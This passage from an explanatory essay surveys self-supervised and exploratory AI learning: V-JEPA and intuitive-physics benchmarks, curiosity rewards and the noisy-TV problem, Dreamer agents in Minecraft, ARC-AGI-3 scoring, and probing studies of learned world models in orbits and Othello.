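People still provided a lot of input. Human operators steered the arm in the 62 hours of video, although the data included failures and the training did not use information about which attempts succeeded. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also provided two pictures of intermediate stages and set when the planner should move from one to the next. They tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

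### Does the model expect objects to behave normally?

Psychologists study what babies know about objects by showing them possible and impossible events. A baby who looks longer when a toy rolls behind a screen and never reappears probably expected it to still exist. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied this violation-of-expectation method to the first V-JEPA. The model is given the start of a video and predicts summaries of the later frames. The researchers call its prediction error "surprise" and count a pair of videos as correct if the error is higher for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%.

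V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys (a set of simple computer-generated scenes), 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. The same was true of the language models Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to say which video was impossible. V-JEPA did well when objects vanished or changed shape, but scored close to chance when they collided or passed through each other. For every model, the researchers chose the length of video context that gave the best score on each property, which will have raised the results somewhat.

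A version trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos still scored above 70% on every property tested in that experiment. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system does not need built-in knowledge of objects to learn intuitive physics. The choice of recordings also made a large difference. A version trained on Something-Something v2, which contains about 168 hours of short clips of people handling objects, scored close to chance, so quantity alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

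### The harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos, many filmed with a moving virtual camera. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls along a path that either has a brick obstacle or is clear, and the ball either changes course or carries straight on. Each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, which makes it harder for a system to succeed from the ball's motion alone.

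| Model | Predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned summaries | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned summaries | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed video | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | – | 96.4% |

V-JEPA's near-perfect result on the older test almost disappeared. Cosmos, which generates video, also did well on the older test, so high scores there did not depend on V-JEPA's method. Much stronger language models have appeared since this comparison, so its figures are of little use for judging them.

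Later studies trained probes on labelled examples of possible and impossible videos to test whether the encoders contain physical information that the surprise score misses. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), every model tested, including video-generation models, reached between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) obtained 57.9% from V-JEPA 2 and chance-level results from a pixel-predicting model. Simple probes can therefore find some physical information in the encoders, but not much.

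Hristov and colleagues also tested what the surprise score measures. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and in each setting it either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform but impossible over the opening. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both settings, so the error depended on how the ball moved, not on whether that motion was possible. A single cut-off for deciding which videos were impossible wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible ones. In other tests, a clip that repeated one frame of a video often gave a higher error than the original, although nothing impossible happens in a still picture.

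The original 98% may not have come from a similar confusion, because those tests used carefully matched pairs, but a high prediction error alone is poor evidence that a model noticed something impossible. The same is true for *LeWorldModel* (2026), a newer model whose error rose when objects jumped to random places. Hristov and colleagues found that its error also rises when only colours change.

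*GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher score on IntPhys 2, 93.3%, from a combination of image encoders that were never trained on video. An encoder summarises each frame separately, and the method measures how smoothly the summaries change. If the first three summaries are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), a fourth at (3, 0) continues the straight line, while one at (2, 1) turns the path by 90 degrees. Given two matched videos, the method picks the one with the less regular path as impossible.

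Internò and colleagues describe the link as "purely statistical" and do not claim that the encoders represent physics. They also used labelled pairs from another benchmark to choose the layer and the measure of smoothness for each encoder. The path jumps when an object vanishes, but it would also jump if someone switched on a light in an ordinary room. If the score holds up, we would learn as much about the benchmark as about the encoders, since a system could come close to human accuracy on IntPhys 2 without predicting what objects will do.

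### Seeing what a child sees

Babies learn these expectations within their first year, from far less visual input than V-JEPA 2 was trained on. Several groups have tested whether the kind of experience babies get explains this, using SAYCam, a set of recordings from head-mounted cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

Most of this work, including *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) and later studies, used the pictures without the speech. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained a network to predict image codes from the recordings and found that broad categories of things emerged without labelled examples. With some labelled examples, the network could also locate objects in a picture much better than an untrained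 one. But its summaries of images depended more on the background than those of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) extended the work to video by training a network to predict hidden pixels in all 472 hours of recordings.

Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network to match frames from one child's recordings with transcripts of what adults said to the child at the time, and it learned to connect many words with the right objects. A parent who says "ball" while the child looks at a ball supplies something close to a label, even if the parent only meant to play. The study is therefore evidence about learning from ordinary family life, but not about learning without human guidance.

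Training on video from a child's viewpoint has not so far helped models learn intuitive physics. Su, LeGris and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam without sound in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025). It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 54% for a model trained on 128 hours of tutorials and 52% for V-JEPA 2. (Bordes and colleagues had reported 57.5% for V-JEPA 2, the best of about a dozen configurations.) Su and colleagues suggest that more or better video may not be enough, and that a child's own movements may provide a missing signal.

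That may be right, but these scores can't establish it, because every model is too close to guessing for the test to show which kind of video is better. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day also sees about 11,000 hours of the world by the age of two and a half, over 20 times as much as the whole collection.

*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) used a larger set of recordings, about 868 hours from cameras on young children. It measured whether V-JEPA's error was higher where the impossible event occurred. On an early version of the model, this local score and the usual average over the whole picture disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, only the average was right, because of errors elsewhere in the picture. By the end of training, the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs, but accuracy had improved only modestly.

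### How people choose what a network sees

These encoders are trained without labels, but people still guide their learning in other ways. Photographers put the interesting object in the middle of the picture, camera operators follow the action, and editors cut the hours in which nothing happens. Internet video is a record of what people thought worth showing to others, even before anyone selects it for training.

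Researchers then select again. Meta's image encoder DINOv3, one of those used in GEOPHYS, learns by giving similar summaries to different crops of the same picture and by predicting the summaries of hidden patches. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's moderation. They then built the training set from three sources:

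- They used an earlier encoder, DINOv2, to sort the images into groups of similar pictures, and sampled evenly across the groups. This left 1,689 million images and kept common subjects from crowding out rare ones.
- They searched the original collection for images that resembled those in existing research data sets, so that the training data would cover subjects relevant to later tests.
- They added research collections directly. In one training step out of ten, the network saw only images from ImageNet, whose makers had chosen pictures to illustrate named categories.

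To measure the effect, they trained one model on unselected images and another on the final mixture, both for a fifth of the usual number of steps.

| Test | Unselected images | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Common objects (ImageNet) | 84.8 | 87.2 |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Animal and plant species (iNaturalist) | 70.1 | 87.0 |
| Paris landmarks | 63.3 | 85.9 |

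Selecting the training images made little difference for recognizing common objects, so a network can learn a lot from unsorted pictures. It mattered much more for telling species or buildings apart, where useful examples are rare in an ordinary photo collection. Part of the gain may come from selecting images that resemble those in the tests.

V-JEPA 2 also filtered a large YouTube collection to favour scenes resembling four research data sets, and manually adjusted how often training drew on each source. The filtering raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. Filtering guides a network much less than labels do, because it changes which events the network sees without specifying what it should conclude about them. But a robot that recorded whatever was in front of it would not have photographers or a filter to select its data.

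### What watching cannot settle

A perfect predictor of recordings could still be wrong about what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose a camera films a lamp and a motor in a workshop. They are on together half of the time and off together the other half. The lamp's circuit might start the motor, the motor might power the lamp, or a hidden switch might control both. All three arrangements produce the same video, so a network trained on it would end up with the same weights in each case. But they differ in what happens if someone turns the lamp on by hand:

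| Arrangement | Chance the motor is on when the lamp happens to be on | Chance the motor is on when someone forces the lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp starts motor | 100% | 100% |
| Motor powers lamp | 100% | 50% |
| Hidden switch controls both | 100% | 50% |

More footage of the same kind would not help. Real video is usually more informative than this, because it shows people pressing switches and pushing objects, and causes come before their effects. A network can learn from these interventions, but it can't choose which ones it sees, and people rarely act at random. If someone opens an umbrella just before it rains, for example, a network could wrongly infer that opening the umbrella caused the rain.

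Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that V-JEPA predicts "only as an observer" and suggest that an agent may have to handle objects to learn how they interact. The 62 hours of robot video partly meet this need, because they record each movement of the arm along with its result. But human operators chose those movements. If they nearly always closed the gripper around an object, the recordings would contain little evidence of what happens when it closes on nothing, and the model could learn this only by controlling the gripper itself.

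## Can an agent learn an unfamiliar environment by acting in it?

An agent that controls its own actions can run experiments that are missing from a recording. For example, it can close its gripper on empty air, or switch on a lamp to see whether a motor starts. But it has to decide what to try, and rewards can't guide that choice until it has received some.

### Learning before the first reward

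In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms. It started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0. An agent that trained on this reward alone never found the goal. All its attempts earned 0, so the rewards gave no signal about which actions were better, just as GRPO learns nothing from a group of 16 wrong answers.

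Luck rarely solves this problem. If a goal requires 20 particular actions in a row and the agent picks each one at random from four, it will succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Engineers can add smaller rewards along the way, but then they have to know the way. The alternative is an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates from its own observations:

total reward = reward from the environment + β · intrinsic reward

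The designers choose β, which sets how much the intrinsic reward counts.

Burda and colleagues used a form of curiosity that rewards the agent for being wrong about what will happen next:

intrinsic reward = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is what the agent sees now, a is its action and x′ is what it sees next. The network φ summarises x′, and f predicts that summary. If f predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the summary is (0.5, 0.5), the reward is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. As a place becomes familiar, f predicts it better and the reward falls, so the agent gets more reward by going somewhere less familiar. With this bonus, the agent in the maze usually learned to reach the goal every time.

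The researchers then removed the external reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used game scores only to measure performance. The better of their two main versions outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent reached 11 different levels. It also learned to avoid dying, although death carried no penalty, because dying sent it back to the start of the game, which it could already predict. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

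These results probably overstate how well curiosity works in general. As Burda and colleagues point out, game designers arrange their levels so that a player who looks for new things makes progress. The agent did worse than random play in a few games, where novelty had little to do with score or the agent explored inefficiently. In an environment that nobody designed for players, novelty might often be a similarly poor guide.

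### The noisy television

Prediction error is a poor guide when something can never be predicted. Suppose one room of the maze contains a television showing static. Like the windblown tree in the previous section, the static keeps the average squared error at 0.25 however long the network trains. Suppose the error for a newly discovered room instead starts at 1 and halves with each visit. The table compares a reward for error with a reward for learning progress, or how much the error falls.

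| Visit | Error: new room | Error: television | Progress: new room | Progress: television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Total after 100 visits | 2.00 | 25.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can be expected to stop exploring and watch a television if it can't predict what will appear on the screen. Burda and colleagues tested this by adding a television to their maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents still reached the goal consistently after enough training. They note that an environment doesn't have to be truly random to have this effect. A network will also keep making errors if it is too small to predict something or can't see its cause.

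The problem and the usual remedy are both old. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using prediction error as a reward in 1991, and that year also proposed rewarding errors that shrink over time.

However, learning progress is hard to measure. A network that trains on one frame of static may then fit that frame slightly better, which looks like progress but will not help with the next frame. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared several rewards in a small world where some cells were random. When an agent was rewarded for the drop in error after a single update, its world model finished with an average error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. An agent rewarded for raw error did much worse than either.

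Hou, An and Du (2025) address this in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* by training a second network to estimate the average error the previous version of the model would make in a given situation. The agent's reward is this estimate minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. In their experiments, this agent explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher on Atari games with added noise than agents using rival methods.

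Another approach is to reward novelty. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1/√N for seeing something for the Nth time. The reward from a television that shows only five pictures soon shrinks, since after 500 views the agent has seen each picture about 100 times and receives only about 0.1 per view. But a television that always shows new pictures gives a reward of 1 every time. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes this weakness in a variant of curiosity that leads an agent to ignore a few repeating images but could leave it stuck forever in front of images that never repeat. Rewarding novelty therefore helps only if the agent ignores noise when judging whether it has seen something before.

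### Acting, modelling and practising

Curiosity tells an agent where to look, but each attempt still takes time in the environment. An agent with a world model can do much of its practice in its own predictions. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced, repeats three activities throughout its training:

1. It acts in the environment and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it received.
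2. It trains the world model on stored experience. The model compresses each image into a short code, then learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game continues. It also has to reconstruct the image from the code.
3. It practises inside the model. Starting from a stored situation, a network called the actor chooses actions, and the world model predicts the results for about 15 steps. Another network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would follow.

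The last step happens without running the game. In a simplified version, suppose the actor chooses three imagined actions with predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the critic estimates the final situation's value at 2. Dreamer multiplies rewards by 0.997 for every step of delay, so this sequence is worth 0.997² × 1 + 0.997³ × 2 ≈ 2.98. If the critic's estimate at the start was lower, say 2.5, training makes the three actions more probable.

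Dreamer learns its world model mostly from reconstructing images, whereas MuZero learned its model only from rewards, search results and estimates of the outcome. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the images from shaping Dreamer's codes, performance suffered far more than when they stopped the rewards from shaping them. This is good evidence that self-supervised prediction can support skilled action. The researchers also used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, which removes much of the tuning people usually do for each new environment.

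### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools in a randomly generated 3D world. To get a diamond, a player has to make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps of training, and none of the three other algorithms in the comparison found any. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025) describes this as the first time, to the researchers' knowledge, that an algorithm had found diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a curriculum.

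The agents were still unreliable. At the end of training, they found a diamond in only 0.4% of games, each lasting up to 30 minutes.

People had also chosen rewards for the steps leading to the diamond. The agent received a reward of 1 the first time in each game that it obtained each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Without the other 11 rewards, the diamond would have had almost no effect on the agent's choices at the start of a game. The agent discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so at 20 steps a second, a diamond 20 minutes away would have counted for about 5 × 10⁻³² of its full value. DreamerV3 had no curiosity reward to compensate, only a small bonus for keeping its choice of actions varied.

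The controls were easier than a human player's, too. The agent could craft an item with a single action instead of arranging materials on a screen, and it didn't have to hold a key down for as long to break a block. It also received a list of the items it had collected. Hafner and colleagues did not show it how to do anything, so their claim about human data is fair, but their list of milestones served much of the purpose of a curriculum.

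In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a newer agent, Dreamer 4, without letting it play Minecraft. It learned from recordings of people playing, first by predicting the video, then by imitating the players' actions in the parts that accomplished useful tasks. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside its world model, with a penalty for moving too far from the behaviour it had imitated.

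| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Its own play | 2,541 hours of human play |
| Learns from human actions | No | Yes |
| Rewards | 12 milestones | 20 tasks, marked in the recordings |
| Controls | Simplified | Mouse and keyboard |
| Length of a test game | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Games with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The success rates are not directly comparable because the controls and time limits differ, and Dreamer 4 received a sequence of prompts during the test that specified each next task. Practice inside the model helped. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model that handles text and images, and trained to imitate the same players.

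Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on all the video but included the players' actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of image accuracy, the model still gained 85% and 100% of the benefit of having every action. It therefore learned most of what it knew about the game from unlabelled video, and needed relatively little data on actions to learn what the controls do. Learning from video is promising for robots, which can break things while they explore, but it takes Dreamer further from learning without human help.

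### Learning the learning rule

In all the systems described so far, people wrote the learning rule. In DiscoRL, a 2025 project involving the DeepMind researcher Junhyuk Oh, the system learned the rule. Such a system has an inner loop, in which agents learn to act using the current rule, and an outer loop, which changes the rule so that agents trained with it earn more reward. Zador similarly describes evolution as a slow process that shapes the faster process of learning.

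This removes one human contribution, but people still choose the environments, the rewards and the method for improving the rule. A rule developed on certain games might also work best on those games, so the important test is how well it works in environments that weren't used to develop it. Oh now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable Intelligence, and Kahn expects the company to use automated research of this kind.

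### Games without instructions

Atari and Minecraft agents practise for millions of steps in the same game they are tested on. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how quickly a system can make sense of a game it has never seen. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has to find out by playing what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), the benchmark has 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games that only the organisers use for testing, and 55 private games for competitions.

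*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, explains the scoring. For each completed level, it compares the number of actions the system took with a baseline from people:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)², up to 115%

If the baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 40, it scores 25%. If it takes 200, it scores 1%. Actions count the same whether the system is exploring, carrying out a plan or restarting a level. Later levels carry more weight in a game's score, which cannot exceed 100%, and the final result is the average over all games.

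People can solve all the games. The best AI systems scored almost nothing when the benchmark came out in March 2026, but scores rose within six months. The ARC Prize Foundation published the later results in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

| Date | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
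| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The last two results come from the same model on the same day. A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game, passes on its actions and manages what it can remember. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the foundation treats the result from it as the one to compare with other systems. The other uses OpenAI's features for managing a long record of past events. The 37-point difference therefore reflects engineering around the model, not anything learned in its weights.

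The formula squares efficiency, so the gap in play may be smaller than the gap in scores. A system that completed every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%, while one that completed every level with 14 times as many actions as the baseline would score 0.5%. A system could also get either score by playing some levels efficiently and failing others, so the score alone does not show how much of a game it worked out.

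The low scores in March may also have reflected difficulty reading the pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without seeing the rules, although a preview version of the model had scored only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. The text versions were not exact copies, since some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout, and clearing a level is an easier standard than clearing it efficiently. Still, the result suggests that a model could be good at discovering rules but score close to zero because it read the grid poorly.

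### What prior knowledge contributes

All the models in the table had learned from human text before they played these games. They could have read that keys open doors, that a shrinking bar often means time or energy is running out, and that the first level of a game usually teaches the basics. People who play ARC-AGI-3 bring the same kind of knowledge, so comparing them with these models is reasonable. But a high score shows only that a system can discover new rules by acting after it has already learned a great deal from people.

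StochasticGoose came closer to learning from scratch. It used reinforcement learning with a convolutional network instead of a language model. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 12.58% in a 2025 preview of the benchmark, the best result of any AI system. More than 1,200 people also played the preview games, and most of their attempts succeeded.

The scores of 12.58% and 0.50% do not establish that learning from scratch was ahead of pretraining in March. The preview had only six games, three of them private. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the preview ranked systems by the levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. A system could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, which suits trial and error far better than the current scoring does.

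A fair comparison would give both kinds of agent the same unfamiliar games and the same number of actions. If the pretrained agent won, as seems likely, that would show that prior knowledge helps an agent learn quickly, but not that the knowledge has to come from people. An agent that had first explored thousands of other simulated worlds might have a similar advantage, which is roughly what Ineffable Intelligence hopes to achieve.

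### The dispute over simulators

Silver's company is building simulated worlds for its agents to learn in. Wojciech Czarnecki, who oversees its science team, previously worked on agents that learned to play capture the flag in teams in 3D virtual worlds, according to Kahn. Like games, simulators let agents practice cheaply and without causing harm, and designers can create as many different worlds as they like.

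Sutton and Javed think this approach will always fall short because the world is too complex for any agent or simulator to capture, a view they call the big world hypothesis. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, they say this is partly because the world contains so many other agents. An agent therefore needs approximations that suit the part of the world it is in, and has to revise them when it moves.

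An agent can need to keep learning even if the world never changes. Suppose the world is the curve y = x², but the agent can store only a straight line. Near x = 1, the best choice is roughly y = 2x − 1. At x = 10, this line predicts 19, but the true value is 100. The agent can switch to y = 20x − 100, which works well there but is wrong by 81 at x = 1. No single line fits the whole curve, however much the agent trains beforehand, so it has to keep learning as it moves along the curve.

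Sutton adds that any simulator is tiny compared with the real world and will get things wrong, such as the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking. Javed's main concern is that people have to build the simulator. To make a drone that navigates by echoes, as bats do, engineers would first have to understand the problem well enough to simulate it. When the interviewer Sonya Huang objected that some companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulation, Javed replied that large teams of engineers repeatedly correct those simulators after comparing them with real roads.

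This is a good argument against relying on one handmade simulator to teach an agent everything, but a weaker one against using many simulators to teach it how to explore. The drone might learn from varied simulated worlds how to test an unfamiliar sensor, then use that skill to learn about real echoes. The two sides disagree about whether such general skills carry over to the real world, and neither has published an experiment that settles the question.

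They agree on more than their companies' plans suggest. Javed accepts that practice in simulation is useful, provided agents learn from "simulators they make themselves". An agent can correct a model it has learned whenever a prediction fails, without waiting for an engineer to notice. Dreamer's world model is such a simulator, although DreamerV3 learned it inside Minecraft, which people programmed.

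MuZero learned a model and then planned with it in 2019, contrary to Sutton's further claim in the interview that no system has yet done so. Javed immediately narrows the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself. A person planning a trip uses abstractions such as "take a flight" and doesn't think about each muscle movement on the way to the airport. MuZero and Dreamer, by contrast, predict the future one short step at a time.

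An agent that never stops learning can suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new experience changes the network's weights in ways that destroy what it learned earlier. Current chat models mostly avoid this because their weights stay fixed while people use them. Sutton and Javed propose giving every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change after any one experience. They would also keep adding new units with random weights so that the network doesn't lose its ability to learn. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but he and Javed still have to combine these methods in a large network, which they hope to do within a couple of years.

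## Do these systems discover laws, or only patterns that predict well?

Dreamer's world model predicts Minecraft well enough for an agent to practise in it, but a model can predict well without containing the law behind what it predicts. Planetary orbits are a good place to study the difference, because we know the law. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses around the sun, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation:

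F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Suppose an astronomer has watched a single planet, which orbits the sun once a year at the Earth's distance. Newton's law and a curve fitted to the planet's past positions both predict that it will move about one degree a day. Now suppose another planet orbits at the same distance from a star four times as heavy. The old curve would still predict an orbit of one year, but Newton's law predicts half a year, because the pull is four times as strong and the planet has to move twice as fast to stay in its orbit. The astronomer could fit a new curve after watching the new planet, but would have to do so for every star.

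More observations of the first planet would not reveal the law, because a force that weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square would produce the same circular orbit if it had the same strength at that distance.

### The inductive-bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for this difference in a transformer, the type of network behind most chat models. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained the network to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

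To find out what the network had learned, they tested how it generalised from a small amount of new data. Many rules fit any small data set, so the rule a network settles on reveals its inductive bias. The test has four steps:

1. Choose the state, meaning the facts that determine what happens next according to the law. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
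2. Create many small data sets in which the right answer depends only on the state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network further on each data set, which researchers call fine-tuning.
4. Compare the copies' answers to new inputs.

If the network's knowledge is organised around the state, inputs with similar states should receive similar answers, whatever the data set. For board games and other domains with separate states, Vafa and colleagues use two measures:

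- respecting state = chance that two inputs with the same state get the same answer
- distinguishing state = 1 − chance that two inputs with different states get the same answer

They rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Both scores are necessary because a network that gave the same answer to every input would score 1 on the first.

The states of planets vary continuously, so for orbits the researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. Across 100 data sets, the network often produced similar outputs for orbits with very different states and different outputs for orbits with similar states.

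They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force on a planet. To see what law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples of predictions:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁ · m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
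| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The oracle's predictions led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the force data contained enough information to find it. A planet's own mass had no effect on its orbit in these simulations, so no network could have inferred the mass from positions. But the network didn't need to, because Vafa and colleagues had included two correct force values from each test orbit in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. A network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also failed.

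This is strong evidence that the network did not generalise according to Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it contained five other laws. Symbolic regression will return a formula even when the numbers are mostly error, and different samples of errors will produce different formulas.

Having the law in their training text did not help language models much either. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. The models' estimates of the rest were mostly poor. The test was small, and much stronger models have appeared since.

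### Success with different training choices

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Its internal map of the bins matched the real one with an R² of only about 0.86, too rough for calculating distances reliably.

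Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training, because small errors otherwise built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity inside it:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
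|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long record the network came to resemble Kepler, and with a short one it came to resemble Newton. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet is at (1, 0), was at (0.980, −0.199) one step of 0.2 time units earlier, and has an acceleration of (−1, 0), towards the star. The formula gives its next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

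The network that saw 100 positions made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to a long record is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour fitting the ellipse over learning the law. Liu and colleagues got a network to learn the law by restricting it to two positions, and they chose two because they knew Newton's equation needs no more.

The high score for force is also less surprising than it looks, because a network that accurately predicts the next position from only two earlier ones has nearly calculated the acceleration already, as the formula shows. Every orbit in the data had the same central mass, so the network could not have learned how force depends on the star's mass. Liu and colleagues showed that Vafa's negative result depended on the training choices, but they did not show that their own network would work for a star of a different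 mass.

### Othello-GPT and the state of the board

The state is easier to study in a board game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on Othello, in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of squares, such as C5 or D6. Nobody gave it the rules, the layout of the board or the colours of the discs.

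After the model Othello-GPT trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on unseen games was still 0.02%.

They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A linear probe got more than 20% of squares wrong. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a flexible probe might have computed the board on its own.

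A second experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network then tended to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using its internal information about the board to choose moves.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe works if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Earlier linear probes had failed because people had described the board differently from the way the network encoded it.

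It also matters how much a probe could learn from the input alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against a floor, what simple parts of the input already predict, and a ceiling, what the full input could predict:

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0.6 covers only 20% of the range between a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1, but 80% of the range between a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 0.75. Garg tested the claims of four influential probing studies, including one about Othello, against a floor of this kind. Some claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained others. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found board features with up to 99% accuracy in seven other language models trained on the game.

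### How complete is the internal board?

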